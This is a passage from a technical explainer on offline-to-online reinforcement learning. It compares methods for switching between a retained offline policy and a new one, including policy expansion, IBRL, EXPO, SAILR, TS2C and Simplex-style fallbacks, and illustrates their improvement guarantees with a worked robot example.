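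Another experiment used IQL for the offline phase and soft actor-critic (SAC), a common online algorithm, for the online phase. On average across tasks, policy expansion again performed better than copying the offline networks and continuing to train them.

The team also removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

- **Freezing.** When the old policy kept training alongside the new one, performance clearly fell. This agrees with the later experiments by Islam and colleagues on frozen models of recorded behaviour.
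- **The critic.** Starting online training with a fresh critic greatly slowed learning and lowered the final result.
- **The recorded data.** Leaving these out of online training also did harm, but less than the other changes.
- **Size.** Two policies have twice as many parameters as one. A single policy with about twice the parameters, partly initialized from the offline policy, gained little, so the advantage does not come from size alone.

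In the 2026 comparison described earlier, pretraining the critic brought little or no benefit. The alternative actions there were small edits of the old policy's own, so a wrong choice usually did little harm. In policy expansion, the alternative comes from an untrained network and may be terrible. A critic that can't yet tell it from the old policy's action is probably much more harmful, which would explain why the results on the critic differ.

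Zhang and colleagues also plotted how often each policy acted. The shares changed during training, in ways that differed between tasks. In the trained agents, the shares also varied within an episode, and the two policies tended to act in different regions of the state space, which suggests that they had specialized to some extent. But continued use of the old policy doesn't prove that it was still useful, since in the toy example it takes nearly half the steps even when it is worse at all of them.

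Another test used recorded data without rewards. This rules out offline reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues trained the retained policy by behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. There was no offline critic to carry over, and the agent could not use the recorded data online. JSRL did worse than it had with offline rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that JSRL depends on the guide to reach good states, which a weak clone may fail to do. Behaviour Transfer, which follows the old policy for shorter stretches, did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and policy expansion matched or sometimes beat the best alternative. An offline critic helps policy expansion a great deal, but the method can work without one.

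These experiments compare how fast and how far the agents improve, but they do not measure the early shortfall. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025) criticize the method for this shortfall in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that because the second policy starts untrained, the agent typically begins online training below the level that offline training can reach, which gives up one of the main benefits of offline training. The toy example supports this criticism.

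### Always taking the higher-rated action

To avoid the loss from choosing at random, the agent can take whichever action the critic rates higher. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) does this with a retained policy that imitates human demonstrations. With an exact critic, the ten-step robot would earn 0.817 while the new policy was worse than the old one, and 0.904 once the new policy reached 0.99 per step.

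Always taking the action the critic rates higher can also turn a small error in the critic into a large loss. Suppose that at every step the critic rates the untrained policy's action at 1.00 and the retained policy's better action at 0.98. The robot then always takes the untrained policy's action and earns 0.349. Under policy expansion with an inverse temperature of 10, it takes that action on only 55 per cent of steps and earns 0.516. The drawback of choosing randomly is that the robot benefits less from a good critic, because it sometimes takes the lower-rated action.

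Hu and colleagues also point out that if the critic stores a separate value for every action and underrates the best one at the start, the agent never takes that action and so never corrects its value. For example, the new policy might improve to 0.99 per step while the critic still rates its action at 0.90. To address this, they use a "soft" variant that makes the same kind of random choice as policy expansion. It worked better than the strict version when the agent received exact measurements of the robot and objects. With camera images, the strict version was good enough, possibly because each update to a large image network also shifts the values of many similar situations, so neglected actions can still end up being chosen.

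The method also uses both policies when it trains the critic. The critic's target for a step uses the higher-rated of the two next actions, and not simply the new policy's:

r + γ · max[Q(s′, a_old), Q(s′, a_new)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The critic therefore learns the value of the composite policy, which is the one that will actually act. If the retained policy can finish the task from s′, the value of reaching s′ rises even when the new policy would fail there. Hu and colleagues found that removing the retained policy from these targets did more damage than removing its proposals during action.

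Unlike in policy expansion, the new policy never learns to imitate the old one. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to teams of agents trained from one person's demonstrations, notes that the old policy only proposes actions, which the critic accepts or rejects. The new policy can therefore learn quite different behaviour, but it may never acquire the old policy's skills, and removing the old policy after training could then reduce performance.

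On a real robot arm, the hardest task was hanging a cloth on a hook. The retained policy, trained on 30 demonstrations, succeeded in 65 per cent of 20 trials. After 30,000 online steps, the combined agent reached 85 per cent, while two other methods that learn from demonstrations reached 15 and 35 per cent. In another task, the arm had to lift a block that started at the edge of the camera's view, where no demonstration had placed it. The retained policy always failed, while the combined agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time after online training.

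Early results were weaker on four simpler simulated tasks, where a rival method had a small lead. That method starts from a pretrained policy and penalizes moving away from the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues attribute the lead to the rival's pretrained networks, and their own agent soon caught up. Their agent could use the retained policy from the first step, but the critic that had to choose it was still learning at first.

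### Keeping the alternatives close

If the critic is still unreliable, the designer can limit how bad the alternatives are. *EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with small edits like those in the 2026 comparison of critics. The agent draws several actions from a pretrained base policy and takes the highest-rated candidate, edited or not, which is also used in the critic's training targets. A limit β caps the size of each edit and ranges from about 0.05 in some tasks to 0.7 in others that need more exploration.

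In tests by Dong and colleagues, EXPO had no large drop in performance when online training began, although the critic and the editing network both started with random weights. They attribute this to the agent staying close to the recorded behaviour. For the ten-step robot, a slightly wrong edit might lower the survival rate from 0.98 to 0.97 instead of 0.90. Even if the critic chose such an edit at every step, the loss per episode would be 0.080 instead of 0.468. A small limit on edits probably works less well when the base policy is poor, since improvement may then require very different actions.

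Across 12 tasks, EXPO needed on average as little as a half or a third of the experience that earlier methods needed. Without the edits, the agent improved much less, because it could choose only among the base policy's own actions and had no good way to explore beyond them. It also performed worse when it chose the highest-rated action only while acting and not when computing the critic's targets.

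The base policy keeps training by imitation on batches that include the agent's own experience, so it is not strictly a retained policy. It is never trained directly to increase value. *OGPO* (2026) describes the method as leaving that to the edits and the choice among candidates. This avoids damage from a bad critic's gradients, but the original behaviour may still be lost if the agent's recent experience is poor.

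### Penalizing uncertain actions

Neggatu and colleagues instead make the rule harder on the action that is more likely to be misjudged. They train two policies offline, a clone of the recorded behaviour and a reinforcement learning policy with ten critics. The agent takes the second policy's action only if

median Q(s, a_new) − f · σ(s, a_new) ≥ median Q(s, a_old),

where σ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates, and the clone's action is a_old. Disagreement among the critics is a sign that the data contain few similar actions. The factor f is larger when the recorded episodes all earned similar returns, because such data probably cover a narrow range of behaviour.

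This would correct the error in the earlier example. If the critics' estimates for the untrained action averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then with f = 1 its adjusted value would be 0.95, and the retained policy's action, at 0.98, would rank higher.

The rule doesn't change how either policy is trained, so Neggatu and colleagues could test it before any online learning. In one medium-sized ant maze, the clone scored 0 and the reinforcement learning policy 2.7, but switching between them scored 71. On expert data for a walking robot, the clone scored 108.2, the reinforcement learning policy 26.7 and switching 105.4.

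On expert data for a hopping robot, the combination scored 37.8, compared with 110.6 for the clone alone. Neggatu and colleagues found that such narrow data made the critics overconfident about unfamiliar actions. Ten critics trained on the same data can produce similar wrong estimates, and then the penalty is too small to matter.

During online learning, the clone stays frozen while the other policy and its critics continue to train. The critics' estimates come to agree in more of the environment, so the clone acts less often without a preset schedule. In a small maze, the agent started with a score of 94 and dipped little or not at all at first, whereas the same reinforcement learning policy without the clone collapsed and did not recover. In several mazes, the clone's share of actions levelled off above zero, even where the agent performed almost perfectly.

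Both policies were trained offline here, so this rule avoids the untrained second policy that Neggatu and colleagues object to in policy expansion. The two methods therefore differ in more than their selection rules, and pretraining the second policy might explain much of the smoother start.

### When the data are wrong

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, studied errors in the data, such as faulty sensor readings or wrongly recorded rewards. They found that a policy trained on corrupted data often gives small probabilities to many bad actions. This matters little if the agent always takes the policy's most probable action, but an agent that samples from the policy to explore wastes experience on the bad ones.

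Their method adds a term to the weight of each proposed action, which becomes

exp(Q/α) + κ · (Q − V)/π(a|s),

where V is the estimated value of the state, κ is a small constant and π(a|s) is the probability that the proposing policy gave to the action. If the critic rates an action below average and its own policy rarely proposes it, the added term is strongly negative and the agent becomes much less likely to take it. The method limits the fraction to the range from −10,000 to 100, so that it mainly penalizes bad actions and gives good ones only a modest bonus. As published, the formula can give negative weights, which are not valid for choosing probabilities, so an implementation needs some additional rule for such cases.

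He and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the recorded data and, during online learning, half of the episodes stored for training. They then evaluated the agents without corruption. The table gives scores, averaged over five seeds, for policies pretrained with a version of IQL designed to resist bad data.

| Setting | Offline policy | Continued training | Policy expansion | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
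| Average of 12 settings | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Hopping robot, corrupted actions | 75.9 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 112.6 |
| Hopping robot, corrupted observations | 78.3 | 29.2 | 45.9 | 73.1 |
| Walking robot, corrupted observations | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.6 | 30.5 |

On average, continued training made the offline policy worse, ordinary policy expansion improved on it, and the robust version improved on it further. But in the last two rows, where observations were corrupted, both versions of policy expansion finished below the offline policy, even though that policy was frozen and available at every step. On the hopping robot, ordinary policy expansion lost more than 30 points. A critic trained on bad observations may fail to select the old policy's action when that action is better.

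The robust version also needs the exact probability of each proposed action. Some newer policies do not readily provide it, such as diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one.

### A choice among several policies

More than two policies can compete for control. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, which trains a large pool of policies offline using a learned model of the environment. Some seek high predicted rewards, and others stay where the model's predictions are reliable. Each policy gets one trial run, and the five best then compete during online learning.

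HiP3 chooses among the policies with LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, instead of a critic. LinUCB predicts each policy's immediate reward from the current state and adds a bonus for policies it has tried less often in similar states. The policy with the highest total acts for one step and then receives further training. This rule suits walking and running tasks, where every step earns some reward. The ten-step robot earns nothing until the end, so the predicted rewards for the first nine steps would not favor the safer policy.

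After 100,000 online steps, HiP3 averaged 88.6 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 54.4 for policy expansion. When the researchers changed the gravity, friction and rewards between offline and online training, HiP3 scored 77.3 and policy expansion 40.3. Much of this lead may come from HiP3's learned model of the environment and not from its selector. MBPO, an older method that also learns such a model but uses no offline data, beat policy expansion in both settings, scoring 71.9 without the changes and 59.4 with them. The pool of policies does seem to help, since HiP3 with a single policy scored lower on all 12 changed tasks.

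HiP3 does not freeze its policies, and its agents still got worse at the start of online learning. In 24 runs on eight tasks, they took a median of 12,000 steps to return to their starting level, and the slowest run took 38,000. The paper suggests delaying aggressive updates or keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

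## When picking the higher estimate is really an improvement

Designs that choose between the retained and the new policy by value seem to carry a guarantee, and the argument for it needs only two premises:

1. In every state, the agent can take the retained policy's action.
2. The agent takes a different action only where that action is better.

With the right definition of "better", it is a theorem that an agent choosing the higher-rated action never does worse than the retained policy. But real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Their critics make errors and may be estimating the value of a policy other than the retained one. In policy expansion, the agent also deliberately takes the lower-rated action some of the time.

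### What "better" has to mean

The theorem is Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem. Let V₀ and Q₀ be the retained policy's values, so that Q₀(s,a) assumes that the retained policy makes every decision after a. Suppose a composite policy μ chooses its actions so that

Q₀(s, μ(s)) ≥ V₀(s) for every state s.

Then μ earns at least V₀(s) on average from every state s.

The proof changes one decision at a time. If μ makes the first decision and the retained policy makes the rest, the expected return is at least V₀, by assumption. If μ also makes the second decision, the same assumption applies from the state the agent has reached, so the expected return cannot fall. Repeating this step for each later decision shows that the expected return is still at least V₀ when μ makes them all.

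"Better" therefore refers to taking one new action and then following the retained policy. For the robot that must survive ten steps, this measure gives the untrained policy's first action a value of 0.90 × 0.98⁹, or 0.750, and the retained policy's a value of 0.817. The first premise holds even if the retained policy performs badly in some states, because Q₀ is lower for any action that leads to them. However, Q₀ is hard to estimate correctly in those states.

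*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extends the theorem to several policies, a result called generalised policy improvement. Each policy has its own value function, and the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the values are exact, the agent does at least as well as every policy in the set.

Picking the action with the higher estimate can also do better than every individual policy. Suppose the retained policy survives each of the first five steps with probability 0.98 and each of the last five with probability 0.90, and the new policy has these probabilities reversed. Either policy alone survives all ten steps with probability 0.534. An agent that picks whichever policy's action has the higher estimate uses the retained policy for the first five steps and the new one for the last five, which raises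 that probability to 0.817. But once one policy is at least as good as the other in every state, the weaker one adds nothing, as Barreto and colleagues point out. The retained policy is therefore worth consulting only while it is still better than the new one in some states.

### An exact critic for the wrong policy

Even an error-free critic can mislead the agent if it evaluates the wrong policy. Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow passage or a long detour. The retained policy takes the passage and gets through 90 per cent of the time. The new policy would get through only 30 per cent of the time, so it has learned to take the detour, where either policy has a 50 per cent success rate.

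A critic that evaluates the new policy without error rates the passage at 0.3 and the detour at 0.5. An agent that follows the higher rating takes the detour and earns 0.5, although the retained policy alone would earn 0.9. The agent could have let the retained policy drive inside the passage, but the 0.3 rating is for the new policy driving all the way.

Policy expansion uses one critic to evaluate both policies' actions. In the IQL version, that critic learns from the actions in the recorded and new data, with extra weight on the higher-valued ones, so it roughly estimates the return from repeating the better actions in the data. That estimate may differ from the retained policy's value. Zhang and colleagues take the critic's estimates as given when they derive their selection rule, and the derivation includes no comparison with the retained policy's return.

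The critic that Hu and colleagues use in imitation bootstrapping comes closer to meeting the argument's requirements, because its targets use the higher-rated of the two next actions. If both policies stayed fixed and the critic became exact, it would rate the passage at 0.9, and taking the higher-rated action would never be worse than running the retained policy. In practice, the new policy keeps changing, and the critic's ratings lag behind it.

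A designer could also train a separate critic for the retained policy alone. Freezing the policy helps because its value then stays the same throughout training. The critic still needs data on unfamiliar actions, and *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a way to collect it. The algorithm runs the current policy until a random moment, takes one random action, and then follows the current policy to the end of the run. The return from that moment on is a direct sample of the value the theorem requires. If the ten-step robot tried one of the new policy's actions per episode in this way, each trial would lower its expected return by at most 0.08.

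### Why the chosen action tends to be overrated

A critic's estimates can be right on average and still be wrong for the actions the agent chooses. At the robot's last step, the retained policy's action is worth 0.98 and the new policy's 0.90. Suppose the critic's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic rates the worse action higher 29 per cent of the time. In those cases, it overestimates the new policy's action by 0.084 on average and underestimates the retained policy's action by the same amount. If the robot made this mistake equally often at every step, its expected return would fall from 0.817 to 0.645.

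The errors in this example are harmless until the agent compares the two estimates. Choosing the higher one selects for errors that favour the new action, so the agent is most likely to depart from the retained policy where those errors are largest.

Real critics are probably worse than this, because their errors are largest for actions that the data do not cover, and an untrained policy proposes many such actions. These errors also spread to the value estimates for earlier steps. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training brings no new experience to correct them.

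Their remedy is to prefer actions with a high lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate. They train two critics and compute the bound as the mean of the two estimates minus half their difference, which equals the smaller estimate. During training, the method shifts each action the policy proposes slightly in the direction that raises this bound. Neggatu and colleagues' handover rule applies the same kind of caution when the agent acts, by penalizing new actions on which ten critics disagree.

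Caution of this kind makes mistaken departures rarer. To restore the guarantee, though, the cautious value of the new action would have to lie below its true Q₀, and the estimate for the retained policy's action could not be too low. Neggatu and colleagues penalize only the new action, so an underrated retained action can still lose the comparison. The penalty also does little when the critics share an error, as they apparently did on the hopping robot. (Some algorithms discussed later use confidence bounds that hold with a stated probability.)

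### How much error the guarantee can absorb

Barreto and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for inexact critics. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, for every policy, state and action, the agent falls short of the best policy in the set by at most

2ε/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The 2 is there because the critic may overrate one action by ε and underrate the other by ε. The division by 1 − γ adds up the loss over all future steps.

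Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.99. With that value, an error of only 0.01 gives a bound of 0.02/0.01 = 2. If returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of another by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 would require every estimate to be accurate to within 0.00025. Few, if any, neural networks trained on robot data come close to that accuracy, and nobody could check it for every state and action.

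The limit is smaller for shorter tasks. When the critic estimates Q₀, the corresponding limit for an undiscounted task of H steps is 2εH. For the ten-step robot with ε = 0.01, this is 0.2, still about a quarter of the retained policy's return.

These are worst cases, and the bound is pessimistic because it doesn't account for errors shared by both estimates. A handover rule depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so if the critic overrates both actions by 0.3, the agent still chooses correctly. A critic can therefore rank two actions well even when its absolute accuracy is poor.

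Kakade and Langford avoid the need for accuracy in every state by changing the policy only slightly. Their agent follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and the new one with probability α at each step. The new policy's average advantage is how much better its actions are than the old policy's, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. If this average is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement, even if the new policy is worse in some states.

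The policy updates that guarantee improvement are tiny. Kakade and Langford rescale returns to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R. If A is the average advantage on that scale, setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a large average advantage of 0.1, the new policy would act on one step in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain would be 0.00125. An algorithm can repeat the procedure many times, but it must estimate the advantage again each time.

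### Counting the cost of each step

The performance difference lemma, also from Kakade and Langford, gives the exact loss instead of a worst case. For a task with a fixed number of steps, in the form that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets as an exercise, it can be written as

J(π₀) − J(μ) = the sum over steps h = 1, …, H of E[V₀(sₕ) − Q₀(sₕ, aₕ)],

where V₀ and Q₀ also depend on the number of steps left, and the average E is over the states and actions that occur when the composite policy μ runs. Each term is the cost of one action, measured as if the retained policy took over immediately afterwards. When the retained policy itself acts, the average cost is zero.

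This works because, if we add each step's reward to the change in V₀ and sum over an episode run with μ, the intermediate values cancel and leave the return minus V₀ at the start. Each step contributes Q₀(sₕ, aₕ) − V₀(sₕ) on average, so the expected sum of these terms is J(μ) − J(π₀).

The lemma implies that if no action of the new policy lowers the expected return by more than c, the early shortfall per episode is at most c times the average number of steps on which that policy acts. For the ten-step robot, one untrained action lowers the chance of surviving that step from 0.98 to 0.90, so c = 0.08. If the new policy acts on a random 10 per cent of steps, it acts at most once per episode on average, so the shortfall is at most 0.08.

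The actual loss is somewhat smaller than the bound. The robot survives each step with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.972, and 0.972¹⁰ is 0.753, which is 0.064 below the retained policy's 0.817. The bound is too high because it counts a loss of 0.08 for every untrained action. A fall early in the episode loses less than that calculation assumes, because the robot might have fallen later anyway, and a robot that has already fallen takes no more actions. Over a hundred episodes without learning, the bound on the early shortfall is 8, and the actual shortfall is 6.4.

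This bound needs no critic to make the choice, only a value for c. But c has to hold in every state the composite policy reaches, including states that the retained policy never visits on its own. If a single new action can put the robot in a position the retained policy cannot recover from, c may be close to 1. The bound would then allow the loss of almost all of the return, even if new actions were taken on only 10 per cent of steps.

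A similar calculation limits the loss from policy expansion's weighted random choice. With an exact critic, the average loss per step is the gap between the two actions' values times the probability of choosing the worse one. A larger gap makes the mistake larger but less likely, and the product never exceeds about 0.28 times the temperature α. At an inverse temperature of 10, the robot can lose at most 0.28 over ten steps, and in the earlier example it lost 0.20. At an inverse temperature of 3, the limit rises to 0.93, which is more than the retained policy's return.

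### Testing whole policies instead

A designer who distrusts the critic can run both policies and count successes. This measures expected return without relying on the critic, but it takes many episodes when the policies perform similarly.

Suppose one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. To rank them correctly, it is enough that the test underrates the better one by less than 0.025 and overrates the worse one by less than 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is off by t or more in a given direction to exp(−2nt²). For 95 per cent confidence in both estimates together, each may fail with probability 0.025, so

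n = ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 2,950.

The designer needs about 3,000 episodes with each policy. If the new policy is worse, testing it causes about 150 more failures than running the retained policy would have. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation requires only about 380 episodes per policy. With either method, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

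Large gaps take far fewer episodes to detect. With the same cautious method, telling the untrained ten-step policy (0.349) from the retained one (0.817) takes 34 episodes each and causes about 16 extra failures. Testing whole policies can therefore catch a disastrous policy quickly, but it is an inefficient way to confirm a small improvement. The result applies only to the version tested, so if training continues, the designer has to decide how often to test again.

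Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how to divide a limited amount of experience between testing and training. They begin with 16 candidate policies for each task, trained offline with four algorithms and four combinations of settings. The agent then has a million online steps, in rounds of 5,000. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate and trains it on 4,000 steps of new experience.
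2. It evaluates the updated candidate for 1,000 steps.
3. It fits a straight line to that candidate's last few scores and forecasts the next few, with a margin of uncertainty.
4. For the next round, it picks the candidate whose forecast needs the smallest multiple of its margin to reach the best score so far.

At the end, the agent returns the highest-scoring version from any round, so a candidate that gets worse late in training does not replace an earlier version that scored higher.

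The table gives average results, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best version that training any one candidate could have produced.

| Use of the online steps | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, with a random candidate | 16.3 |
| Testing only, then the best candidate as it is | 28.6 |
| Training one random candidate | 64.3 |
| Training all candidates equally | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 82.3 |

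With 750,000 online steps instead of a million, active selection scored 76.6, still well ahead of training one candidate (63.2) or all of them (60.8). It was weakest on a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where it averaged 64.6 and 53.6. Candidates there often went a long time without improving, so the agent could use all its online steps trying one after another without finding out which would eventually improve.

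In an earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce testing by first estimating each candidate's return from the recorded data. The estimates could be badly wrong but often correlated with the true returns, so the agent used them only to decide which candidates to try first. The later version leaves them out because of their limited accuracy.

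Running the policies does not remove the bias towards overrated ones either. An evaluation of 1,000 steps may cover only one full episode of a walking task, and the highest of up to 200 such scores is probably due in part to luck. Averaging over more episodes would reduce this bias but leave fewer steps for training.

The method also aims to make the final policy as good as possible rather than to limit the early shortfall, so it ignores poor returns along the way. Bozkurt and colleagues give a small example in which this goal favours early risks. An agent has three training rounds and keeps only its best result. The safe option produces a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The risky option produces a policy worth 3 or 2, with probability 0.1 each, and 0 otherwise. The safe option is better on average, 0.9 to 0.5, but the best plan is to start with the risky one, because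 two rounds remain in which to get the safe result. A hospital would start with the safe option if the outcome of every round affected its patients.

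## A fallback that steps in: when the old policy can and cannot rescue the new one

With a fallback, the new policy acts until a trigger hands control to the retained policy. The trigger checks every action, so the protection lasts the whole episode, and the new policy can practise every part of the task from the start.

A jump-start guide stays in the kinds of states it normally reaches because it runs uninterrupted until the handover. A fallback starts wherever the new policy has left the agent, which may be a state the old policy would never have reached. A good guide can therefore be a poor fallback. The reverse is also true, since a policy that only brakes may prevent most crashes but will never lead a robot to its goal.

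### The rule from control engineering

The design comes from control engineering, where Lui Sha described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to the simple one when necessary. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

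Foo's lecture slides on the 2001 paper list three requirements for the switch:

- It must happen before the system leaves the set of permitted states.
- The simple controller must be able to control the system from that point.
- The system must then stay within the permitted states and settle at its target.

The states that meet all three requirements form the recovery region, which is smaller than the set of permitted states. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is still in a permitted state, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at the edge of the recovery region. For many systems, engineers can calculate that edge with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls while the simple controller is running. If the quantity starts below a certain level, it stays below that level.

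Engineers still use this approach for systems with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to limit what a learned controller may do, without trying to verify the controller itself. But the calculation is reliable only if its model of the system is accurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, and the original design may then no longer work.

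An offline-trained policy usually comes without a known recovery region. Its designer may know how well it does on average from the usual starting states, but not which other states it can recover from. The learning methods below estimate this region instead of calculating it as the engineers do.

### Comparing an action with the fallback's own risk

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduce a method called SAILR. It assumes that the designer can recognise unsafe states, such as a fallen robot, and that the agent can't leave them once it is there. Let F(s,a) be the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the retained policy acts from then on. Let F(s,π₀) be the same chance if the retained policy takes over immediately. (The paper discounts later failures.) The retained policy takes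 over if

F(s,a) − F(s,π₀) > η,

where η is the extra risk that the designer will tolerate in a single action.

For the robot that must survive ten steps, an untrained action at the last step raises the risk of falling from 0.02 to 0.10. At the first step, it raises the risk over the whole episode from 0.183 to 0.250. With exact estimates and η = 0.05, the trigger blocks every untrained action, and the robot matches the retained policy's expected return of 0.817.

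The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma, which adds up the cost of each action. If the estimates are exact and η is zero, the composite policy is no more likely to reach an unsafe state than the retained policy alone, however bad the new policy is. Otherwise, the risk is at most the retained policy's estimated risk from the start plus

(η + σ)/(1 − γ),

where σ is the most by which the estimate can understate the risk from one step to the next. With γ = 0.99, keeping this extra risk to 0.05 would require η and σ to total no more than 0.0005.

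The retained policy only has to be safe from the usual starting states. If the new policy proposes an action that leads to a state where the retained policy is unsafe, F is high for that action and the trigger blocks it. The difficulty is then estimating F accurately for states the retained policy may never have visited.

The rule also stops intervening when the retained policy can't help. If that policy would fall anyway, no action can add much risk, so the new policy keeps control and can try something else. A rule based on total risk would keep switching to the retained policy in these cases.

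However, a fixed tolerance can let many small losses add up. Suppose the new policy improves from 0.90 to 0.95 per step. Each of its actions now adds at most 0.03 to the risk, so with η = 0.05 the trigger never fires. The new policy then takes all ten steps, and the robot's expected return falls from 0.817 to 0.599 even though the new policy has improved.

During training, an intervention counts as the end of the episode for the new policy, with a reward of −1. The new policy therefore learns to avoid interventions, so that it can eventually run without the fallback. But if the best policy uses actions that the trigger blocks, the agent may never learn them.

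Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated robot that earns reward for circling at speed and on a running "half-cheetah". SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than standard methods for learning under constraints, by orders of magnitude on the half-cheetah. One version used a simple rule based on the height of part of the cheetah's body. It had no violations during training, but the policy it produced was consistently unsafe without the fallback.

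The fallbacks in these experiments were not trained offline. For example, the circling robot's fallback simply braked. The guarantee covers only safety, so an agent that always brakes could satisfy it without earning any reward.

### A teacher that the student can outgrow

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to reward. They call the retained policy the teacher and the new policy the student. Some earlier methods let the teacher take over whenever the student's action differed too much from the teacher's. Under such a rule, if a cautious teacher always stays behind slow cars, the student can never overtake, even when overtaking is better.

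In their method, TS2C, the teacher takes over only if the student's action is worse by more than a tolerance ε:

V₀(s) − Q₀(s, a_new) > ε,

with Q₀ averaged over the actions the student might take. These are the teacher's own values, as the policy improvement theorem requires. If they are exact, the composite policy's expected return is at least

J(π₀) − ε/(1 − γ),

and the possible loss is smaller if the teacher steps in more often. Unlike SAILR's guarantee, this one directly limits the early shortfall. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10 per episode, half the bonus for reaching the destination in the driving experiments.

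The values have to come from a critic, so Xue and colleagues first train several critics on data from the teacher driving alone, with noise added to its actions so that it reaches a wider range of states. The teacher then also takes over when the critics disagree strongly about the student's action, a sign that the car is entering unfamiliar states. The student is penalized for the step before each intervention, so it learns to need fewer.

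The designer can also subtract a penalty for crashes from the reward. But the resulting limit on crashes rises with the return, so a student with a higher return than its teacher may also crash more.

In a driving simulator with 100 training scenes, the team tested teachers of high, medium and low ability, with four random seeds. The student reached about the same performance with each teacher within 200,000 steps, and had fewer crashes and lane departures during training than students trained with two earlier teacher–student methods. With the weaker teachers, the students in those earlier methods stayed close to the teacher's level. The teacher's share of the driving fell quickly once the student began to act.

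### Limiting how far the new policy can stray

A fallback can take over only partly. In *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the agent takes the new policy's action if it is close enough to the retained policy's. Otherwise, it takes the action within that limit that is nearest to the new policy's.

Their guarantee concerns a cost, such as overheating or waiting time, which is separate from the reward. At every step h of every episode,

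agent's cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × retained policy's cost so far + h·b,

where the designer chooses λ and b. For example, if λ = 0.1, b = 0.5 and the retained policy would have run up a cost of 20 by step 10, the agent's cost at that point can be at most 27. This holds in each individual run, whereas the limits for SAILR and TS2C apply only to averages over many runs.

The agent can't observe the costs the retained policy would have incurred, because that policy isn't in control. Instead, it calculates a safe allowance for departing from the retained policy's actions, using constants that the designer must know in advance. These constants describe how sharply costs and future states can change when the current state or action changes slightly. The allowance grows by at least a fixed amount at each step, and any unused part carries over.

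The designer must also know how much the retained policy can amplify a disturbance. If two runs of that policy start in slightly different states, the distance between them must stay below a known multiple of the initial distance. An old heating controller that always brings a room back to the same temperature meets this condition easily, so the new policy can have a lot of freedom. If disturbances grow under the retained policy, the new one can hardly depart from it. For a walking robot, where a tiny difference can decide whether it falls, the designer may have no useful bound to supply.

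Yang and colleagues tested the method on scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions without making users wait too long. The method never broke its cost limit, but ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning did. If the best actions are far from the old policy's, though, the agent can't reach the best possible reward, however long it trains.

### When the rescuer is in unfamiliar territory

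A policy trained offline is reliable mainly near the states in its data. Suppose the ten-step robot follows a marked path in all the recordings and must finish on that path. The new policy drifts one metre further from the path with each step, and each of these steps has the same 0.98 survival rate as a step by the retained policy. The danger comes when the retained policy takes over and has to bring the robot back in a single step, which is less likely to succeed the further away the robot is. If the robot gets back, the retained policy finishes the episode at its usual survival rate of 0.98 per step.

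| Where the retained policy takes over | Chance of surviving its first step | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| On the path | 0.98 | 0.817 |
| One metre away | 0.95 | 0.792 |
| Two metres away | 0.70 | 0.584 |
| Three metres away | 0.20 | 0.167 |

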